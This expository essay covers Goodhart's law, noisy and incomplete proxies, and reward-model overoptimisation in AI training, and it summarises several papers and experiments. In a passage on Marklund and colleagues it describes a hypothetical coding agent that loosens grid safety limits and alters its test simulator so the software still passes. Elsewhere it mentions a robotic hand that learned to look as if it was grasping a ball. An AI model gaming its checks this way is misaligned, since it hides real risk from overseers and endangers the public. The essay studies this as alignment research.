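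Worley could reply that nobody can be certain of d, and that a wide search is a good way of finding exceptions to it. That worry is serious, but it shows only that error might take over.

### A thermostat with a noisy thermometer

Worley's claim about control systems can be tested by calculation. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target. At each step the thermostat measures x with an independent random error e, which averages zero and has variance s², and corrects a fraction k of what it measures. The next deviation is

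new x = x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke

Because e is unrelated to x, the variances of the two parts add:

new variance = (1 − k)² × old variance + k²s²

If k is between 0 and 2, the variance settles at a level where the old and new values are equal. Solving for that level gives

steady variance = s² × k/(2 − k)

At k = 0.5 this is one third of the noise variance. If the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, the room's temperature varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 0.35 degrees. This spread is no larger after a year than after a day. A fixed offset doesn't build up either. If the thermometer always reads 0.7 degrees too high, the room settles 0.7 degrees below the target and stays there.

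Worley is right in one sense, because once the thermostat has corrected the starting deviation, all the remaining variation comes from measurement error. But that variation is limited and may be much smaller than the deviation the thermostat removed. A room that starts 10 degrees too cold is about 0.01 degrees too cold after ten corrections, apart from the effect of measurement error.

Optimisation pressure could also mean a larger k, or correcting more aggressively. The last column below adds draughts, which change the temperature at random between corrections. These changes and the noise each have a variance of 1.

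| Fraction corrected, k | Steady variance, noise only | Steady variance, noise and draughts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.3 |

A thermostat can correct too little or too much. Above k = 2 the temperature swings grow without limit, but they would do so even with a perfect thermometer, so measurement error isn't the cause.

The thermostat aims at a fixed temperature, so the calculation doesn't cover someone who wants as much of something as possible and who may keep finding options with larger and larger errors.

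### Why the tails decide

Suppose someone considers only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. A very high score requires a high true value, a large error or some of each. Which is most likely depends on how quickly true values and errors each become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so the probability density of each at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). A score of 10 made up of 5 from value and 5 from error has a density proportional to e^(−12.5) × e^(−12.5), or e^(−25). If all 10 comes from error, the density is proportional to e^(−50). The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so a higher threshold selects for more value as well as more error.

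When the true value and the error both have heavier tails, with densities proportional to e^(−√x) for positive x, an extreme score usually has one extreme cause. For a score of 10, an even split has a relative likelihood of about e^(−4.5), and getting all 10 from one source has about e^(−3.2), which is 3.7 times as likely. For a score of 100, a single source is about 60 times as likely as an even split. If the error has a heavier tail than the true value, the extreme cause is nearly always the error, and the option's true value is likely to be about what it would be for an option chosen at random.

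Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem for each case. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of V and that V has a finite average.

- If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, so that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance of exceeding t, and V has no upper limit, then the expected V rises without limit as the threshold rises.
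- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, then the expected V returns to its average over all options.

They call the second result "catastrophic", but it means only that the selection achieves nothing. With independent errors, selection can't do worse than a random choice on average, because a higher true value always makes it easier to pass the threshold.

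Kwa and colleagues also simulated picking the best of up to 65,536 options. With normal errors, the true value of the top scorer kept rising as the number of options grew. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 options. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never got clearly above zero. The published measurements that Bailey collected also have heavy-tailed errors, so the second theorem is relevant to real measurements.

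These theorems describe what happens in the limit, and a practical search may stop well before reaching it. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a measure is exact except that one score in a hundred contains a typing error that adds 10.

| Number of options | True value of the top scorer | Without slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
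| 10,000 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

With 100 options there is usually at least one slip, and an ordinary option wins because of it, so comparing only 10 would work better. With 10,000 there are about a hundred slips, and the best of the hundred affected options wins. Because the error never exceeds 10, comparing enough options eventually overcomes it.

### Weak and strong forms of the law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They call it the *weak* form of Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to about zero as selection becomes stricter, and the *strong* form when it becomes negative. They assume independent errors in all the cases below.

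| True value | Error | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation fades very slowly; true value keeps rising |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
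| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Correlation becomes negative |

(In a power law, the density falls as 1/x^β for some fixed β, much more slowly than in a normal distribution.)

Among options that pass a threshold, an independent error can make the better ones score lower on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this by how far a power-law error tends to exceed the minimum needed to pass. When such an error exceeds x, it does so by x/(β − 2) on average, so the excess tends to be larger when the required error is larger. With β = 4 and a threshold of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 and scores 15 on average if it passes. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9 and scores 14.5 on average if it passes.

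A correlation near zero is a poor warning sign by itself, because in the normal case the correlation among the top scorers also goes to zero while their true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this form *benign* and reserve "strong" for cases in which the true value falls to its minimum, so the two papers use "strong" differently.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If score and true value have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9 this limit is about 48%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too strict as a general rule. In the normal example the correlation is 0.71, so the limit would be 100%, which rules out any selection, but choosing the best of 100 options worked well. Even in their own example with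 two power laws, the harm began only at around the top four-millionth of the options, while the formula set the limit at about the top 1 in 256.

### When the error depends on the choice

Most of these results assume that an option's error is unrelated to its true value, which is often false. A clumsy swindler and a skilful one may offer equally bad investments, but the skilful swindler's will look better.

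Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes a reward as

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

where α is between 0 and 1, and the spurious feature is something that raters rewarded but that doesn't make an answer good. In one example α is 0.6, and a language model can give three answers to a question.

| Answer | Original probability | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
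|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average quality is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. The worst answer has the highest reward, but a developer who checked the reward against a sample of ordinary answers would probably be satisfied with it. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(p × reward), where p is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Gans calculates the figures at the two ends of the table below, and the others follow from the same formula.

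| Pressure, p | Probability of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

Training first makes A more common and B less common, which improves the answers. Under greater pressure, C replaces A because its reward is slightly higher, and the system ends up worse than it was before training. An independent error could not cause this decline on average. The decline also doesn't require a heavy tail, since none of the three rewards is extreme.

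Dependence doesn't always cause such a reversal. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the expected true value of options scoring above a high threshold t is approximately

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse option. But score and true value would then be negatively correlated among ordinary options too, and anyone who checked a sample would find out. In Gans's example, a sample of ordinary answers gives the opposite impression.

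Making a measure more accurate can even make the choice worse. Kwa and colleagues consider true values that vary normally with a variance of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 are measured with an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others are measured exactly. An option can score above 6 either by being worth more than 6 or by being worth between −1 and 1 and having a large positive error, and the second is more than a million times as likely. However high the threshold, the expected true value of the options that pass can't get much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but it should tend to 1, because an option worth nearly 1 needs a smaller error to pass than others in that range do.) If every option had an error with a standard deviation of 2, the expected true value would rise without limit, because the best options would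 also have a chance of a lucky error.

If the worst options have the largest errors, stricter selection can lead to the worst possible result. In one model by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true values are never negative and average 1, and options with lower values tend to have larger errors. For one choice of parameters, options scoring above 20 have an expected true value of about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes the decline faster in this model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls without limit, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. Only the heaviness of the tail varies, so checking the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem.

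El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommendation algorithm that gradually changes what the user wants. The designers' measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't regard this as strong evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate fairly well with a goal and still lead to a very bad choice.

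### Which failures vanish as the error shrinks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure. *Regressional* failure is the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In *extremal* failure, selection leads to conditions where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Causal* failure occurs when the person who relies on the measure breaks the relation by intervening. In *adversarial* failure, someone with different aims does the damage. The mosquito counts could fail in all four ways:

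| Kind | How the counts mislead | Would more accurate traps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Some counties have high counts by chance | Yes, and the problem vanishes as the noise does |
| Extremal | Traps fill up where mosquitoes are very common | Only if the traps also work at those numbers |
| Causal | The government sprays around the traps, so the counts fall more than the mosquito numbers | No |
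| Adversarial | A contractor bribes the surveyors | No |

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, since every inexact measure diverges from the goal to some extent. It is also the mildest of the four when errors are normally distributed, so it is not usually the one that ruins a choice. For example, if the error's variance is 0.01 and the variance of the true values is 1, the option that measures best out of 100 has a true value about 0.025 below its measured value, on average.

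Testing under ordinary conditions may not reveal the extremal kind. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone could calibrate it perfectly in moderate winds and still choose a dangerously windy site for a building.

In the causal kind, even an exact measurement can mislead. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a developer uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The measurements can be accurate, but building many windmills will slow the wind. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by changing them causes a similar failure, because the marks no longer depend on what the pupils learned. The adversarial kind often works through one of the other three. A contractor might bribe the surveyors, but could also spray only around the traps.

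If "error" means any difference between measure and goal, including differences that appear only after someone intervenes, then all four kinds do vanish as the error shrinks to zero everywhere. The proof that the top scorer is within 2d of the best option covers them all. But no calibration carried out in advance can establish such a limit for conditions that the search itself will bring about. (It is harder still if the measure leaves out something that matters.)

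### Using the knowledge that a measure will fail

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong argues that just knowing that Goodhart's law applies can be of some use. Suppose a factory wants to make nails but can count only straight pieces of metal. The count would be 1,000 under all-out production, 50 under moderate production and 10 under its present methods. If the count for all-out production is equally likely to be 2,000 too high or 2,000 too low, the errors cancel on average, and the factory should maximise the count. But if its managers also know that maximising the count would leave them worse off than their present methods, the count can't be too low. The expected value of all-out production then falls to −1,000, and moderate production looks best.

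A commenter objected that this knowledge excludes very little. The managers could still choose a slightly different extreme plan, which they know nothing about and which might also do badly. To rule out all the extreme plans, they would have to make the further assumption, often a reasonable one, that similar plans have similar errors.

Worley's deeper objection is that Armstrong treats the gap between the goal and the measure as a definite difference, although people know their goals only through measurement. Worley's example is a program that learns what Worley finds beautiful. Its predictions can be compared only with Worley's answers, which are measurements of a sense of beauty that nobody can inspect directly.

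Another commenter replied that this example combines several problems. Asking someone about beauty repeatedly may change the answers, which is a causal failure. An AI system that chooses the questions could exploit the person's biases, which is an adversarial failure. If the system has only a fixed set of answers, it must extend them to things the person has never seen, which is partly a problem of extremes and partly the ordinary difficulty of learning from a sample. These problems call for different precautions, some of which people can take without observing the goal directly. For example, the system's designers could stop it from choosing its own questions. Similarly, someone who knows that traps fill up can distrust very high counts without knowing how many mosquitoes there are.

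## What is lost when a metric leaves out something that matters?

A measure can be exact and still cover only part of what people care about. Suppose the hospital that rewards its wards for low temperature readings had perfect thermometers, and nobody tampered with the readings. Its managers still could not learn from the readings whether patients were in pain, had slept or knew how to take their medicine at home. A ward that spent all its time on fevers would neglect these things.

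### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when pursuing such a goal does harm. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, each of them a number, and has four parts:

- *True utility* is how good a state of the world is for the people who set the goal. It rises with every attribute.
- The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others.
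- A resource limit rules out states that cost too much. Cost also rises with every attribute, so nobody can have everything at once.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

An optimiser, such as an AI system, changes the world until the proxy is as high as the limit allows. This model includes no noise and no cheating.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement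 and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

Suppose the service started with levels of 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. It could pass through the best state on the way to the final one, so the designers might see a real improvement at first. The last steps do the most damage. Going from levels of 7, 7, 1 and 1 to the final state raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if full optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose it had settled while diversity was still above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, and spending them on revenue would raise the proxy. The proxy could therefore still rise, which contradicts the assumption that the optimiser had finished. The same argument works for any omitted attribute.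 The system reduces diversity because diversity uses resources without adding to the proxy, and it need not be hostile to diversity to do so.

This need not be a bad result, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case with two features, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. A unit of resources always does twice as much good when spent on y as on x. The best state therefore has no x, and maximizing the proxy reaches it.

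### Happiness without beauty

In Neth's main example, the two features might be happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature needs, so true utility is highest with equal amounts of both features. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are each about 3.32, and true utility, x + y, is about 6.64.

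A hypothetical town council can't measure beauty, so it maximises happiness alone. The town starts with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, which together use 16 of its 20 units of resources. The council first uses the remaining 4 to raise happiness. After that, it can raise happiness only by giving up beauty.

| Happiness, x | Beauty, y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
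| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Raising happiness takes away more and more beauty. When happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, a small gain in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much, and by the end, by nineteen times as much. The town ends up worth 1.75 less than at the start. But a town that starts with 2 of each, worth 4, can end with the same happiness and beauty as the first town and gain 0.25.

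Neth distinguishes two ways of measuring the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the result with the best possible state and is about 2.4 for both towns. *Actual proxy loss* compares the result with the starting point and is 1.75 for the first town and −0.25 for the second. If finding out how to maximise true utility would reduce that utility by less than 2.4, the council would do better to find out than to maximise happiness alone.

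### When is a loss guaranteed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that either exceed the resource limit or are worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

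Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −100, maximising happiness would take it to 4.32 instead of 4.25, and true utility would be about −95.7. The council would have given up a hundred units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their recommendation example as a case of this theorem too, but it doesn't quite fit. Squares of negative numbers are positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them.)

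Neth finds Compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower bounds may not be low enough for any harm to occur. The town that starts with 2 of each satisfies the condition and still gains, because beauty can't fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states as before, and the first town still ends up worse off, but Compactness no longer holds.

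Whether the condition is too strong depends on what it is for. A condition for unlimited loss should exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. But someone choosing a metric usually wants to know whether there will be any loss at all, and Neth is right that Compactness doesn't settle that.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Full optimisation pushes all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so it can't end in one of these best states. The condition assumes very little, because people need to agree only on which states are best, not on how to rank the others. It also establishes little, because both towns satisfy it and one of them still gains from optimisation.

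*Actual Balance* compares the result with the present instead. It requires that some omitted feature is now above its lower bound, and that every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Full optimisation must then end in a worse state than it began. The first town satisfies the condition, because the best it can do without beauty is 4.25, below its present 6. The second town doesn't, because it starts at 4. Actual Balance requires people to rank states but not to put numbers on them.

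Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. An academic department that maximises its number of publications might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of them would make up for it. That is plausible for a department doing decent research. But given the theorem about omitted attributes, the conclusion follows directly from Actual Balance, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the condition holds in a particular case. It is least likely to hold where things are already going badly. If a relief agency counts only the calories it delivers during a famine, people will be much better off even though it neglects the taste of the food. The agency would still have to check that it had left out nothing more serious, such as whether the food is safe, because one important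 omission could undo the benefit.

### Only in the long run

All these results describe the outcome of optimisation taken to its limit, and they don't establish how soon the harm begins. Neth concedes this, quoting Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before proxies fail. In the first town, happiness can rise from 3 to 4, four fifths of the possible gain, before true utility falls back to its starting level. If the council stops before that point, the town is better off than when it started.

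That calculation assumes that the council wastes nothing. In the model, an optimiser can take any route to the highest proxy, including one that immediately raises happiness to 3.1 and destroys all the beauty. To guarantee a short-run gain, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser gives up omitted attributes only to raise the proxy. If the proxy also consists of the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, small increases in it raise true utility. But the guarantee covers only small increases, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds. Neth's suggestion of stopping when things get worse also depends on someone noticing that they have.

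### Can an optimiser separate the things people value?

The proof that omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds relies on giving up a little of something the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase something it includes. In *Proxy misspecification and the capabilities vs. value learning race* (2022), a forum post listed in GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law* index, Sam Marks questioned whether this trade is usually possible. An AI system changes attributes only through its actions, and each action affects many attributes at once. Marks argues that in easily reached states of the world, the things people value tend to rise and fall together, so the more of them a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise those without raising the rest.

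Suppose the council in Neth's example can only plant parks, which add equally to happiness and beauty. If it starts with 3 of each and cares only about happiness, it will plant parks until it has 3.32 of each. This is the best possible state, even though nobody has measured beauty. Now suppose the council discovers that it can sell parkland to pay for free concerts, but the law lets it give up at most one unit of beauty by doing so. It will end with 3.91 of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, a total of 6.23, which is less than the best possible but more than the 6 it started with. Without the law, it would sell all the parks and end with a total of 4.25.

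The same incomplete goal can be harmless, slightly harmful or very harmful, depending on what the optimiser can do. Marks accepts this and concludes that a proxy is good enough at a given level of capability if its error is within a certain margin, and that this margin shrinks as AI systems improve. However, systems that learn their objectives from people may also get better at learning them. The error in the learned objectives would then shrink too, and Marks doesn't predict whether it or the margin will shrink faster.

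A commenter on the post complained that the model assumes its conclusion. If increasing any attribute always takes more resources, there will always be trade-offs, and the commenter said that the real world often doesn't have them. The complaint is fair where there are resources to spare. A town with 2 of each feature uses only 8 of its 20 units and could improve both at once. But time, money and attention run out, and strong optimisation pressure tends to use up whatever is spare. Another commenter argued that the race can go badly in more ways than it can go well, and that this puts the burden of proof on the optimists, but the number of ways doesn't show how likely each one is.

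To settle the disagreement, we would need to know whether the things people value keep occurring together as a proxy is optimised harder. Existing correlations can't show this. In Gans's example, the reward tracked quality well among ordinary answers, but heavy training still favoured the worst one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful.

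One such test would be to raise the pressure in stages and, at each stage, separately measure what the proxy omits. The council could hire surveyors to judge the town's beauty after every round of changes. If beauty kept rising along with happiness, Marks's correlations would have held up to that point. If beauty began to fall while happiness rose, the council would have found a way to increase one without the other. Repeating the test with more capable optimisers and with better-learned objectives would show whether the former make this happen earlier and the latter delay it.

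Marks suggests looking at markets too, since they already optimise for profits, customers' ratings and professional reviews. If the air conditioners on sale are very different from what buyers want, the margin of error may be narrow even for an optimiser as strong as a market. Both kinds of evidence can reveal only omissions that somebody has thought of and can find a way to measure. Results from today's optimisers also might not hold for much more capable ones.

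### How much information a proxy must carry

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure incompleteness in bits of information about what the designer wants, instead of counting missing attributes. In their model, a designer sets a reward, and an agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses whatever maximises that reward. The reward is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

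They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. An untrained robot choosing its movements at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot pursuing a random goal could make the world unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes.

In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This makes a huge blackout more likely. The designer could forbid this trick after spotting it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

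The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the reward must carry if the agent's average result is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. The other quantity is

D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

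where v is the threshold, on a scale whose maximum is 1, and q is the average result of optimising a random goal plus half its standard deviation. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The division by p is needed because it isn't enough to identify one good outcome, which will probably turn out to be unattainable. The designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. If p is one in a million, the reward must carry about 4 million bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such answers would need at least 4 million of them.

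Marklund and colleagues think no one could come close to meeting the real requirement. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the information needed to pick out some acceptable outcome, which can be much less than a full description of it. If one outcome in a thousand were acceptable, about ten bits would identify one, however long its full description was. The terabytes are needed only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all conceivable sequences of events, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

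It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. This excludes the kind of learning that Marks's hopes depend on. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a whole group is no easier to reach than one of its members. However, if some group of equally good outcomes, such as those in which the grid keeps running as it does today, were attainable in almost every environment, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to about D.

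The argument depends on three more assumptions: the designer never revises the reward, the agent maximises it without limit, and whether an outcome is good has nothing to do with whether it is attainable. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it.

Their companion result, *Goldilocks' law*, is more encouraging. An agent starts by choosing at random among the best untrained policies, and moderate optimisation pressure then makes it more likely to choose those with a higher proxy reward. However few bits the designer may use, some combination of proxy and pressure improves the average true reward, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they are.

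The proof uses a proxy made by adding independent noise to a small multiple, k, of the true reward. As the pressure rises from zero, the average true reward at first grows at a rate of k times the variance of the true reward among the starting policies. Suppose there are two equally likely policies, worth 0 and 1, and k is 0.1. The variance is 0.25 and the rate is 0.025, so a pressure of 0.1 raises the average only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

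Goldilocks' law guarantees that a helpful proxy exists, but the proxy a designer actually uses may not be helpful. The proof uses a proxy that is very noisy but leaves nothing out. When a proxy omits something important, even optimizing for it slightly can do harm. If Neth's town already has happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, it has no resources to spare, so true utility starts to fall as soon as the council tries to make people happier.

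## What do AI systems learn when their reward is measured with error?

Whether a flawed reward does harm depends on how its errors are distributed and on what a system can do to obtain the reward. Experimenters can test a particular reward by training a system on it and scoring the results with a better measure. For a task such as writing a helpful answer, the best measure available is human judgement, but such an experiment needs so many judgements that it becomes very expensive.

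### The rise and fall of a gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of people to judge answers. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used its choices to train and test proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

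They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model wrote n answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changed the language model itself. They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from their starting values. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 raises it only to about 3.2.

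With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. These curves fitted the gold score:

gain from best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers, and falls if there are more. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula based on results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

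Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although Marks's argument about capable optimisers suggests that the larger model should exploit a proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to settle the matter.

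If the proxies' errors had been normal and independent of the gold score, the gold score would have kept rising, as it did in the example of choosing the best of a hundred options. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell because optimisation produced answers unlike any the proxies had learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, a proxy could keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped improving the answers. This is the extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. It is a plausible interpretation of β, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

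The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may share errors, in which case a proxy would look better against a gold model than against people. Their design also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier experiment they mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

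### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took a curve used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fit about as well, so the curve's exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting the objective for length did not stop quality from declining with further optimization.

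Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with √(log M). In their theory, growth is this slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution averages no more than √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37%.

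The pattern held when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, and did not train one.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

In the model by Rad and colleagues, as long as J, the gap between the pass rates of right and wrong answers, is positive, random marking errors only slow learning. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each problem came with three tests, whose results were treated as the correct marks. They reversed some of the marks at random during training, then scored the model with correct marks on 90 other problems.

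The system scored 89.0% when all the marks were correct. On average, reversing every mark in up to 20% of the groups of answers lowered the score by less than 1 point, reversing them in 30% lowered it by 2 points, and reversing them in 40% lowered it by much more. Each average comes from only a few runs, and the 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A short calculation shows why learning survives. Since training compares answers within a group, reversing the whole group's marks turns an adjustment A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average adjustment is

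(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At 30%, the average adjustment is 0.4A, which is smaller but still in the right direction. Reversing 10% of the marks for individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it by about 1 point, even though J was the same in both cases. Each of these scores is an average of only two to six runs, but they suggest that J alone doesn't determine the result even when errors are random.

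Results from other experiments differ on how much random error is tolerable. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues in which the marks for 40% of mathematics questions were wrong. One Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of marks were wrong, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. In another experiment, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The systems in that experiment were trained for a fixed time and penalized for moving away from their starting point. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that training settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not necessarily make up the loss.

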